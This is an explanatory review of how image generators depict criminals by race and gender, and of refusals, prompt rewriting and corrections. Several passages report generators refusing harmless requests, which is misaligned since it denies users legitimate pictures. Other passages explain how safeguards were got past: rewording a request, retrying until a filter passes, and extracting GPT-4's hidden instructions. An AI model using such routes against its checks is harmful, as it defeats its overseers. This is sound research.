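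That seems to conflict with the idealised example, in which guidance alone added 35 points, probably because real captions leave much less open. A caption about a "muscular bearded" athlete nearly determines the gender, so guidance has little to exaggerate. Short prompts leave more open, and small changes to them can have large effects. Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Crime audits use similarly short, open prompts, so the near-zero figure for full captions probably doesn't apply to them.

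There is much less data on race. AlDahoul and colleagues compared SDXL's 10,000 pictures of "a person" with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which they treat as its training data. White people made up 63% of the LAION faces but 47% of SDXL's, and every other racial group was more common in SDXL's pictures than in LAION's. Men made up about half of the LAION faces and 65% of SDXL's. They conclude that the training data can't fully explain the model's biases.

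Their comparison has the same weakness that Seshadri and colleagues identified. They drew a random sample from a high-resolution part of LAION-5B and kept pictures whose text contained "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man". Many of those captions state a gender, which the prompt "a photo of a person" does not. Still, the result for race goes against the usual expectation that a model exaggerates the majority. Even when the prompt had no crime word, SDXL drew Black people more often than they appeared in the sample, so its Black majority for "a criminal" is probably due partly to this default and partly to the word.

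Girrbach and colleagues tried the same kind of comparison for race as for gender, but the results were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who weren't White appeared with each word. The training data associate crime words with Black and Middle Eastern people, and several generators do too, but nobody has measured how much of the generators' association comes from the data. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on the original captions and one on a version with the racial skew in crime pictures removed.

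Without such a test, it is hard to explain why models differ. Stable Diffusion 3's images of gang violence, for instance, included almost no Black people. Its developers may have used different training pictures, a different encoder or different settings, but researchers can't tell from the finished images which of these caused the result.

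## What happens when a prompt describes a crime?

Recent commercial image generators usually draw pictures involving crime when asked. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent three products 280 prompts about everyday situations, 20 of them about policing and crime, and repeated them for 31 combinations of language and country. Google's Imagen 4 drew every one. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 failed on 105 of 8,960 prompts after five tries each. Policing and crime, immigration, and politics were among the subjects it refused most often, but it refused at most 20% of the prompts on any of them.

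Drawing the crime as asked is one of four possible responses, and each can happen at a different point in the system.

| Response | Where it happens | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Draws as asked | Image model | A thief with a visible face |
| Refuses | Check before generation, or check on the finished image | A message and no picture |
| Hides the person's identity | Image model, or a rewritten prompt | A thief in a mask or hood |
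| Alters the description | Language model that rewrites the prompt | A thief with details the user didn't choose |

### Filters and rewriting

Besides the checks before and after generation described earlier, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check between them, in which a safety model reviews the text and any uploaded photos. The last check comes after the picture is finished, so the system can draw a robbery and then withhold the picture.

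OpenAI tested these checks with prompts that its staff designed to produce prohibited images. The table covers four policy areas related to crime for one of the product's two image models.

| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Prohibited image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

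Even hostile prompts usually produced a picture that broke no rule. Some of these pictures may be toned-down versions of the request, and others may come from prompts that were less dangerous than their writers intended. The result for extremism was zero, but the true rate could be several percent, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts.

This test also can't detect the stereotypes that the audits measured. A picture of a Black thief breaks no rule, so it would presumably count as safe, and a generator that drew every thief as Black could get a perfect score.

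Rewriting is harder for users to notice than a refusal, and it can determine what a thief looks like, just as it determined the cab driver's gender in the earlier example. To test whether rewriting changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriter of their own. They concluded that the rewriting introduced national stereotypes. They didn't test race, and few of their prompts involved crime, so this shows only that a rewriter can add a stereotype before the image model draws anything. xAI also rewrites prompts, but outsiders can't check whether this adds stereotypes, because since about March 2026 its system has returned an empty field instead of the rewritten text.

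### What the rules prohibit

Companies' rules place few limits on a crime prompt that names no group. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" and for illicit activities. Requesting a picture of a burglar for a home-security leaflet breaks neither rule. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans content that facilitates "violence or the incitement of violence", which also allows a portrait of a burglar. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are stricter about what an image shows. They ban gore, which they define to include "images of shooting or bombing someone", so a user can request a portrait of a murderer but not a picture of the shooting.

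The rules are vaguer about prompts that link a crime to a group, such as "a Black thief". Midjourney tells users to avoid images that people could see as racist or "in some way derogatory to a community". Google bans content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech". OpenAI bans harassment and hate-based violence, but its policy doesn't mention stereotypes. A clear rule would be hard to write, because a racist and a film-maker who has cast a Black actor as a thief might request the same picture. A rule about individual requests can also do little about a pattern that appears across thousands of open prompts.

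A request to turn a real person's photo into a picture of a criminal comes closest to clearly violating the companies' policies. OpenAI bans defamation and using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Midjourney bans images of real people that could "harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm". A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists using someone's image without consent as a sign of misuse.

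xAI's best-known restrictions on real people concern sexual images. Its site carries SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which promises to "maximize your control" within limits of law and safety. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the clause on altering a real person's image, which covers depictions "in an intimate or sexual context". The editing limits that xAI added to its chatbot Grok in January, which Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported, concerned revealing clothing. An edited photo of a neighbour robbing a shop would have to break some other rule.

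In 2023, Midjourney had a rule against "disrespectful" content but didn't always enforce it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in *AI image tool Midjourney is being used to generate conspiratorial and racist images* (2023) that users had made pictures of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, committing crimes.

People working in news, history and fiction often need pictures of crimes. Google announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it may allow exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. OpenAI's policy offers exceptions to specific partners, case by case. Midjourney's guidelines list no exceptions, so a history teacher who wants a picture of an assassination faces the same ban as anyone else.

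A company can't see the prompts people give a model they've downloaded. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, has an acceptable use policy too, but it can't refuse a prompt that someone runs on their own computer.

### "Thug" and "terrorist"

Peinl tested how downloadable models respond to crime words without a filter or rewriter, then added language models to see whether rewriting the prompts would help. He generated four images per prompt with each of three models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux.1 [dev] and a model based on SDXL. The SDXL-based model's four thugs were all Black and looked like people in a police file. He judged the two newer models' images of thugs to be clearly less biased.

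For "terrorist", Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux drew masked figures, which Peinl calls an elegant solution because no ethnic background is visible. The masks avoid linking a particular kind of face with terrorism, but a headscarf or a desert street can still suggest an ethnicity, and a user who needs a recognizable character doesn't get one. These models had no filter, so the masks must come from what they learned in training. It is unknown whether the developers intended this.

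Flux doesn't always draw masks, or at least not ones that prevent people from assigning a race. In Porikli and Porikli's audit, people labelled two-thirds of the terrorists Flux-1 drew as Middle Eastern. The two studies worded their prompts differently, and four pictures are too few to show how often the model hides a face.

Masks can also distort an audit. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of a terrorist, 80 of them masked, and 15 of the 20 visible faces look Middle Eastern. Software that counts only visible faces would report that 75% look Middle Eastern, although a user would see such a face in only 15% of the pictures. Auditors should report the share of hidden faces separately.

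Peinl then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama to analyse each prompt for likely bias and write four replacements for it. The results for crime words were uneven:

- For "thug", ChatGPT's prompts produced a woman in a gang-like outfit, a biker, a masked graffiti sprayer and a hooded man in a dark alley.
- Mistral's prompts for "thug" produced four White men.
- For "terrorist", Claude came up with a hacker, but its other three prompts failed to produce meaningful pictures.
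- ChatGPT wrote only one prompt for "terrorist". It avoided Arab-looking men but added no variety.

ChatGPT's images of thugs are the most useful set, because the people differ in clothing and setting as well as in gender. But two of the four are partly hidden, so some of the improvement comes from showing less of the person. Mistral just replaced one uniform group with another. "Terrorist" may be harder to vary because it suggests fewer familiar kinds of people than "thug" does. The next section covers whether adding diversity terms works for prompts in general.

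### Making a face look criminal

Some users start with a photo and ask for changes. Datta and colleagues gave AI-generated faces to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini and asked each model to make the person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, and either with or without a criminal record. One version of the request asked for this directly and told the model not to add text or signs or turn the photo into a mugshot. The other described a thriller character who would turn out to be innocent or to have a criminal record. The models complied with more than 97% of these requests.

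A model could change a person's race as asked without the criminal record affecting the picture, so compliance alone doesn't show that the model associates crime with a particular appearance. To check for this association, the researchers used a separability test. They trained an image classifier to tell the "criminal" pictures from the "innocent" ones and measured its accuracy on a balanced set of new pictures. If the criminal record had no effect on the pictures, the classifier would be right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. As a control, they split the pictures from each condition in half and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart.

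| Comparison | Gemini, direct | Gemini, thriller | GPT, direct | GPT, thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and innocent | 77% | 71% | 86% | 87% |
| Two halves of innocent | 46% | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| Two halves of criminal | 43% | 52% | 51% | 49% |

The classifier did much better than guessing when the requests differed and no better than guessing when they were the same. Both models therefore made consistent visual changes to show a criminal record. The accuracy also gives a minimum for how different the two sets are. With equal numbers of each kind, no classifier can do better than

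$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{TVD}}{2}$$

where TVD is the total variation distance, applied here to whole pictures and not just to shares of race or gender. An accuracy of 87% means a distance of at least 0.74 out of 1, and 71% means at least 0.41. These are rough figures, because the margins of error on the four accuracies are about 10 to 12 percentage points.

The test can't show which stereotype is behind the changes. Both conditions covered the same four races, so the classifier didn't succeed simply because one set contained more Black people. But the models might have added stubble, tattoos, a scowl, harsher light or darker skin, and the classifier would have used whichever was easiest to detect. Or they might have added a smile and a clean shirt when asked for someone without a criminal record.

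High accuracy can be misleading, as an earlier version of the experiment shows. The first direct request had no instruction about mugshots, and the classifier reached about 97% accuracy on GPT's pictures. The researchers then found police backgrounds and placards in the pictures. Because these props don't show how the model depicts a criminal's face, the researchers added the instruction and ran the test again.

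The researchers checked their results for sexual orientation more thoroughly. The "gay" and "straight" pictures could still be told apart after the researchers cropped them to the face (85%), and when they kept only fairly neutral expressions (72%). These checks didn't cover the crime pictures. Since every edited picture has an original, a simple next step would be to measure how skin tone, apparent age and expression change with each edit. This wouldn't require asking people to judge who looks criminal, which the researchers deliberately avoided.

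Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a different result. It refused no requests, but the classifier could barely tell its pictures of criminals from its pictures of innocent people (54% for the original direct request and 61% for the thriller). Its "gay" and "straight" pictures were as easy to tell apart as those of the other models, so Qwen can make this kind of edit, but it apparently had no consistent way to show a criminal record. A model can therefore accept the request without giving criminals a recognizable look, although a user who wanted a visible change would be disappointed.

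The crime experiments used artificial faces for ethical reasons, so they don't directly show what happens to photos of real people. In a side test with 100 real photos and the prompts about sexual orientation, Gemini refused 2.75% of requests and GPT refused 21.25%. GPT's rate was within its range for artificial faces, so real photos don't seem to have triggered much extra protection. The main tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Informal spot checks as late as August found similar behaviour, but newer models may respond differently.

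### Uneven refusals

A system has refusal bias if it refuses prompts at different rates depending on the group they mention. Castleman and Korolova studied this bias in sexualized prompts about girls. They argue that it can leave some groups less protected from harmful pictures and make such pictures of them seem more normal.

In the photo-editing study, before the researchers changed the wording of their direct request, GPT refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look Black with a criminal record and 17.3% of requests to make someone look Black without one. It refused the criminal version more often for every race, but the gap was largest for Black people. One argument for this difference is that the stereotype of Black criminality does more damage than a picture of a White burglar, but it also gives everyone else less protection from the same edit.

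This protection was also fragile. After the researchers added the instruction about signs and mugshots, refusals fell below 3%, even though they still asked for a criminal-looking face. OpenAI's checks may have been reacting to the fake police photos rather than to the idea of a criminal face.

Trying again can also get a user past a refusal. Datta and colleagues repeated each request about sexual orientation five times. Gemini was mostly consistent, but GPT sometimes refused a request and then accepted the identical one. If a system refuses with probability $r$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of getting at least one picture in $n$ tries is

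$$1 - r^n$$

A filter that works most of the time will stop a casual user much more reliably than one who keeps trying. A request that fails 80% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time, although real requests vary and the system may refuse some of them every time.

In the same tests, GPT refused requests for Asian and Hispanic people more often than those for Black and White people, a different pattern from the one for crime. Balestri describes earlier tests in which it was easier to get violent pictures of men than comparable pictures of women from ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Such differences could add to the skew that users see. For example, if a generator draws equal numbers of male and female attackers, and its final check blocks 10% of the men and 50% of the women, men would make up 64% of the pictures that reach users.

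Refusals can also depend on which country a prompt is about. When Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, it refused 72% of political prompts about China in Simplified Chinese and 50% of those about Russia in Russian, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. It refused few prompts on other subjects, including crime.

### The cost to journalism and fiction

Stricter filters also stop more legitimate requests. OpenAI (2025) measured this for GPT-4o's image generation, using thousands of artificial conversations. Letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the checks on prompts and finished pictures, raised the safety score from 0.969 to 0.975 but lowered the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals from 0.899 to 0.830. The extra refusals may be worthwhile if the pictures they prevent are bad enough, but harmless requests are probably far more common in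 everyday use than in a safety test.

Some refusals have no obvious benefit. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models with prompts based on common stereotypes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 refused some prompts every time, including one about a bartender "being described after taking a customer's order". Dai and colleagues suggest that combining a group with a request for a description triggers the refusals. Or the model may not have recognized some of these prompts as requests for a picture, since it sometimes answered with text in the chat interface.

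Altering the description also causes problems, especially for historical subjects. The language models Peinl tested mostly kept prompts such as "Viking" accurate, but three of Mistral's four kings of England were women, and ChatGPT's rewritten prompt specified a female pope. The models did worse with long, specific prompts. For example, they flagged the gun in a prompt for a soldier with a gun. A crime novelist who describes a scene in detail could have the same problem, and might not find out why the picture is wrong if the product doesn't show the rewritten prompt.

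The case for refusal is strongest when the picture would show a real person as a criminal, because that person is an identifiable victim and few honest uses depend on a realistic fake. News organizations have little need for such pictures, because an invented photo of a suspect could mislead readers even if the generator had no racial bias.

The case for refusing a prompt is much weaker when the character is invented. Refusing "a thief" prevents one possibly stereotyped picture but doesn't change the association in the model, so a user who asks instead for "a man climbing through a window at night" may get the same face. The refusal also deprives a thriller writer of a useful picture.

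Exceptions for fiction also have a weakness, because a system can't reliably check how a user intends to use the picture. Datta and colleagues requested pictures for a thriller that didn't exist, and both models still made the "criminal" faces look different from the "innocent" ones.

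## Can the associations be corrected?

Researchers have greatly reduced the racial skew in pictures of criminals, but only in downloadable models and mostly by choosing each person's race, gender or skin tone before generating the picture. Asking a model for more variety works much less well, and can make the skew worse when the prompt includes words about crime.

### Asking for a different picture

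The simplest correction is for users to request someone who doesn't fit the stereotype. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "a white poor person", most of the people still had dark skin, and the model only added features such as blue eyes. Many of the pictures of "a white terrorist" had the long beards that Americans associate with Middle Eastern men. Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt produced more varied software developers and flight attendants but not more varied terrorists. The researchers suspect that the model associates "diverse" with "not white".

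Peinl notes that mainly older models ignore explicit descriptions, so someone using a current product can probably get an image of a White terrorist by asking for one. The user still has to notice the stereotype and care enough to write another prompt.

In *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) tested a more general phrase that Bansal and colleagues had proposed in 2022. They asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney v5 and SDXL for photo portraits of people such as "a lawyer" and "a felon", then added to the prompts that all individuals can be a lawyer, or a felon, "irrespective of skin color". Each model made 12 pictures per prompt.

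The phrase led the models to draw lawyers with darker skin, and Midjourney and SDXL drew every lawyer that way. The phrase also strengthened the models' existing tendency to draw felons with darker skin.

Adding only the words "skin color" had a similar effect, so the models were apparently reacting to those two words and not to the sentence. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to captions that mention skin color only when the person isn't white. When they searched for "skin color" in LAION-5B, most of the pictures showed people with darker skin.

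### Why criminals are harder than lawyers

A correction that always pushes toward darker skin reduces stereotyping in pictures of lawyers but increases it in pictures of felons. Retraining can have the same problem. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, published by the AI company Runway, describes retraining Stable Diffusion on artificial pictures of people of many ethnicities, ages and professions. The retrained models drew more women and more people with darker skin, and a fairness score improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. This change is useful for "a CEO" but could make pictures of "a prisoner" more stereotyped.

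Even a correction that works in both directions involves a trade-off, because depicting a smaller share of criminals as members of one group means depicting a larger share as members of others. In Porikli and Porikli's test, for example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 98% of terrorists as Middle Eastern and 2% as Black. An equal split among six racial groups would reduce the Middle Eastern share to 17% but raise the Black share to the same level. An equal split by gender would make half the terrorists women.

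Showing a group more often as judges is arguably good for it, but showing it more often as terrorists is not. This is why Peinl opposes adding women to criminal scenes beyond what statistics support. Still, a stereotype does harm largely by tying a trait to one group. If a generator draws terrorists from every group in similar numbers, its pictures no longer single out one group, even though several groups appear as terrorists more often than before.

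### Hidden additions, from DALL-E 2 to Gemini

Developers can also add demographic terms to prompts automatically. In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it had changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without stating race or gender, so that the pictures would reflect the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This result doesn't show how closely the pictures matched the world's population.

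OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but users found evidence that it was adding words such as "black" or "female" to prompts. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Adobe researcher Richard Zhang entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". Any words added to the end might then appear on the sign. The picture showed a Black woman holding a sign.

The change had limits. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E now drew people with a range of skin tones for occupations, but when they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman appeared to be listening to someone else. Fraser and colleagues found smaller skews in DALL-E 2 than in Midjourney or SDXL, but DALL-E 2 still tended to draw felons with darker skin.

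OpenAI later used more explicit instructions. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in December 2023 the philosopher Derek Leben extracted instructions from GPT-4 that told it to specify people's gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later.

*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 and found that small differences in wording determined whether the system added diversity. It expanded "a group of rich people" into a prompt for "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. Its expansion of "rich people" didn't mention diversity. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed a young man who appeared to be white. Most crime prompts also describe a single person, so a rule that adds diversity to groups might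 have missed them too.

Google had the opposite problem in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced racially varied pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. As Popular AI recounts, Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but failed to allow for cases where this was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Meta's generator drew similar criticism for racially diverse pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

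The images of Black and Asian soldiers in Hitler's army were historically inaccurate. They also show why adding diversity is difficult when the trait is negative, because they put members of groups the Nazis persecuted in Nazi uniform. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, by Wan, Wu and colleagues, has since introduced a set of 756 fact-checked test cases to measure how much such additions reduce accuracy.

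### What rewriting achieves and costs

Assigning race and gender at random works much better than asking for "diversity". AlDahoul and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether a prompt specified the person's race and gender, and add a randomly chosen race or gender if it didn't. With SDXL, this reduced the share of security guards who were Black from 87.5% to 17.8%. They report results for occupations but not for crime words.

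Peinl had language models write four different prompts for each request. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of people at work, the share of people of colour rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%, depending on the language model. The better language models described specific people, but the others sometimes replaced "a photo of X" with "a photo of a diverse group of X", which gave the user a group instead of one person.

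Rewriting a prompt took about 20 seconds on Peinl's university hardware, longer than the 14 seconds needed to make four pictures. Smaller language models took about half a second, but the one he describes in most detail didn't predict the biases. It kept adding requests for "diverse representation", which a picture of one person can't show.

Automatic prompt rewriting also gives users less control. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images, and rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. The figure covers all kinds of rewriting, not only demographic additions. In another case, a developer asked DALL-E 3 for a girl called Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewritten prompt assigned an ethnicity to each child.

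### Steering the model from inside

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the prompt alone and adds a second push to the guidance step. If $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the ordinary guided prediction, a simplified version is

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{fair}} = \tilde{\epsilon} + g\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

where $e$ is an extra instruction, such as "female person", and $g$ is its strength. Changing the instruction from picture to picture produces a mix of people. The method needs no retraining, but someone has to supply the instructions and have access to the model's internals, so ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't apply it.

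*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) intervenes even earlier, shifting the encoded prompt toward chosen attributes before generation begins. In tests on FLUX with 100 pictures per profession, this increased the variety of genders and races, and the pictures still matched the profession about as well as before.

Such corrections can also change other parts of the image. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked for the face of a "successful man with his house". Earlier methods changed the man's race but also his house. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the model's attention layers, kept the house the same. If a method changed a burglar's race but also put him on a poorer street, it would replace one stereotype with another.

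### Twelve versions of SDXL

AlDahoul and colleagues corrected SDXL by retraining it, and they tested the result on "criminal" and "terrorist". They call the corrected model SDXL-Inc. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers used SDXL to make pictures of people in 21 professions for each of 12 combinations of race and gender, such as Asian women.
2. They retrained SDXL separately on each of the 12 sets, with captions that named the profession but not the race or gender. This gave 12 sets of weights, each of which tends to draw one kind of person.
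3. For each new picture, the program picks one set at random. The user's target determines the odds, and the researchers gave every set the same chance.

The correction also worked for crime words, although none of the training pictures involved one. The researchers made 10,000 new pictures each of "a criminal" and "a terrorist" with the corrected model, and the shares of each racial group were much closer to equal than in the original SDXL. They show these shares in a chart but don't list the numbers. Men and women each made up about half of the people for every word tested.

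For occupations, the program chose each race equally often, so each should have made up 16.7% of the people. Among doctors, however, the software classified 27.7% as Middle Eastern and only 5.7% as Latino. Together they make up 33.4%, almost exactly the share expected for two groups, so the weights meant for Latino people were probably producing many people whom the software labelled Middle Eastern. If the same happened with "terrorist", the corrected model would still draw too many people who look Middle Eastern.

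The method is also less reliable with detailed prompts. The intended race appeared in 87% of pictures of a person in front of the Eiffel Tower but in only 60% of pictures of a person with green hair and glasses.

A model that varies the race of the terrorists it draws can still give every Middle Eastern man a beard. AlDahoul and colleagues therefore retrained SDXL separately, on real photographs from Flickr, to make people of the same race look less alike. On a measure where 1 means identical, the average similarity between pictures of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41.

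### Setting a target in advance

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose a target and then divide the pictures accordingly. If the user wants $N$ pictures and group $i$ should make up a share $q_i$, the program makes about

$$N_i \approx q_i N$$

pictures from a prompt that names that group. For occupations, GPT-4o can look up population figures and report its sources and its confidence. If no suitable figures exist, the program aims for equal numbers of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

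The researchers used this equal target for "a person suspected of a crime". They rejected arrest records as a target because arrests partly reflect policing. The uncorrected model, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion called Realistic Vision v5.1, mostly drew people with darker skin. After the correction, each skin type's share was within two percentage points of 16.7%, or eight or nine of the 50 pictures, which is about as close to equal as possible.

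The test measured only skin tone, so the suspects could still have shared other stereotyped features. The researchers didn't check whether naming a skin tone also changed the clothes, setting or expression. They avoided the words "a criminal", whose associations might be harder to correct.

To compare their method with earlier ones, they made 50 pictures for each of 30 occupations and sorted skin tones into light, medium and dark. They measured the error as

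$$\text{error} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share the model drew and $q_i$ is the target of one-third. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that drew only one skin tone would score 0.667.

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
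| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Nizam and Davis | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

EntiGen comes from the same work by Bansal and colleagues as the phrase Fraser and colleagues tested. It also shifted the images strongly toward dark skin, and 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin. This result supports Fraser and colleagues' finding with a much larger sample.

ITI-GEN learns what to add to the prompt from example photographs. It also made the pictures too dark in this test, but AlDahoul and colleagues' version of ITI-GEN still produced at least 40% White people for four out of five detailed prompts. A correction that works with one model and set of prompts may therefore fail with others.

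The results for low-status jobs are probably the best guide to crime prompts, because the uncorrected model already tends to draw darker skin for them. Fair Diffusion reduced the error for high-status jobs but nearly doubled it for low-status ones. Only Nizam and Davis's method reduced the error in all three groups.

Dividing the pictures in advance can also be misused. When the researchers set an extreme target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, 86% of the people pictured had the darkest skin type, and someone could use the same setting to make every criminal Black.

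### Correcting several characteristics at once

Most corrections deal with one or two characteristics, and correcting one can skew another. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues built a tool to measure these side effects in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* and found that changing ethnicity or age can make the gender balance better or worse. *FairImagen* (2025) describes a correction method and reports that the results for gender and race sometimes diverged when it corrected both.

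*DebiasPI* (2025) tested whether DALL-E 3 could balance its own output across illustrations for 200 news headlines. Given a list of genders to choose from, it drew 71% men. When asked for equal shares, it produced them only when a separate program counted the choices already made. Balancing race and gender together worked less well than balancing only one of them.

Choosing the combination in advance, as SDXL-Inc does, avoids much of this problem, but each added trait multiplies the number of combinations. Adding three age groups to SDXL-Inc's six races and two genders would require 36 sets of weights instead of 12. Neither SDXL-Inc nor Nizam and Davis's test corrected age for crime prompts.

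### Do newer models improve by themselves?

Newer models aren't reliably more balanced without a specific correction. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion with the same 20 occupations and five prompt templates. Each model made 2,000 pictures, and software labelled the gender and race of the people shown.

| Model | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|
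| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% |

The share of men rose and then fell, while the share of White people rose gradually. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more women overall, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models. Its results also depended more on the wording of the prompt.

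The study covers only occupations, and associations with crime words may have changed differently. Schneider and Hagendorff found that Stable Diffusion 3 drew almost no Black people for gang violence, which suggests a much larger change in those associations. Peinl also found that newer models drew less biased pictures of "a thug". These results show that an association can weaken or even reverse between versions, but not that models will keep improving.

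There is less evidence on commercial models. Gupta and Brown made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, covering five of the most stereotyped occupations. Roughly two-thirds of the people were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. Gupta and Brown call this comparison exploratory.

A correction in one product evidently doesn't guarantee balanced results in its successors. In Balestri's test, software labelled almost everyone OpenAI's more recent GPT Image 1.5 drew as white, three and a half years after OpenAI said it wanted DALL-E's pictures to reflect the world's population. According to Popular AI, OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it still aimed for a broader range of people and that the model should follow users' explicit preferences.

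Researchers have started testing corrections on recent commercial models. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses a knowledge graph, a structured collection of linked facts, to refine prompts. Its tests included GPT-Image-1, GPT-5-image, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. But the main successes with crime words come from SDXL-Inc and Realistic Vision, both versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Which target?

All of these methods need a target, and a correction can work technically but still use the wrong one. The table shows what four possible targets would mean for SDXL's pictures of "a criminal", at least half of which currently show a Black person.

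| Target | Pictures of "a criminal" |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | About 17% from each of six racial groups, half women |
| Population shares | Depends on the country, about half women |
| The model's neutral default | 47% White, 33% Black, 3% Asian, 35% women |
| No visible identity | A masked or hidden face |

Equal shares for each racial group are easy to define and check, and they don't require crime statistics. But they depend on the choice of groups. Splitting "Asian" into East Asian and Southeast Asian would turn six groups into seven and raise the Asian share of pictured criminals from about 17% to 29%. Small minorities would also make up a far larger share of pictured criminals than of the population.

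Population shares avoid that problem and rest on the reasonable idea that an unspecified criminal could be anyone, but the developer still has to choose a population. OpenAI chose the world's in 2022, but Baum and Villasenor point out that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik should look different from one in Tokyo. Peinl suggests country-specific defaults that users can change. Population shares would still make half of the generated criminals women, which is far from the prison figures. A developer could use prison statistics for gender and population shares for race, but would then have to explain why it used crime statistics for gender but not for race.

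Making a model's images of criminals match the race, gender and age mix of its images for neutral prompts removes exactly the association that the crime word adds. This correction makes most sense when the neutral images are balanced. In Balestri's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image mostly drew young White women for neutral prompts, so the corrected model would mostly draw criminals as young White women too.

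Hiding the face, as two of Peinl's models did for "terrorist", avoids choosing among groups. Bianchi and colleagues give a more basic reason to consider this, arguing that some prompts, such as one for the face of a poor person, are harmful in themselves because no face can show such a trait without dangerous assumptions. The same applies to "the face of a criminal". But a film-maker storyboarding a robbery needs a character with a face. For that user, the most defensible default is probably to show groups in proportion to their share of the population, as long as the user can change it.

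## What harm do such images do?

Nobody appears to have tested whether generated pictures of criminals change what viewers believe about crime, so the evidence of harm comes from related cases. Generated pictures of accountants, financial managers and Middle Eastern people have changed viewers' answers to questions about those groups. Altering a suspect's race in a television news story has changed some white Americans' attitudes toward Black people. Racist generated videos and generated suspect portraits also exist, but their effects on viewers are unknown.

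| Evidence | Pictures from a generator | About crime | Effect on viewers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure experiments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Television news experiments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Racist videos and advertisements | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Suspect portraits | Yes | Yes | No |

Pictures can cause representational harm by demeaning a group, even if they don't change anyone's mind. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that such pictures could also make members of the group feel alienated or lower their self-esteem, but they base this on general psychological theories and didn't test it.

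### Generated pictures and viewers' beliefs

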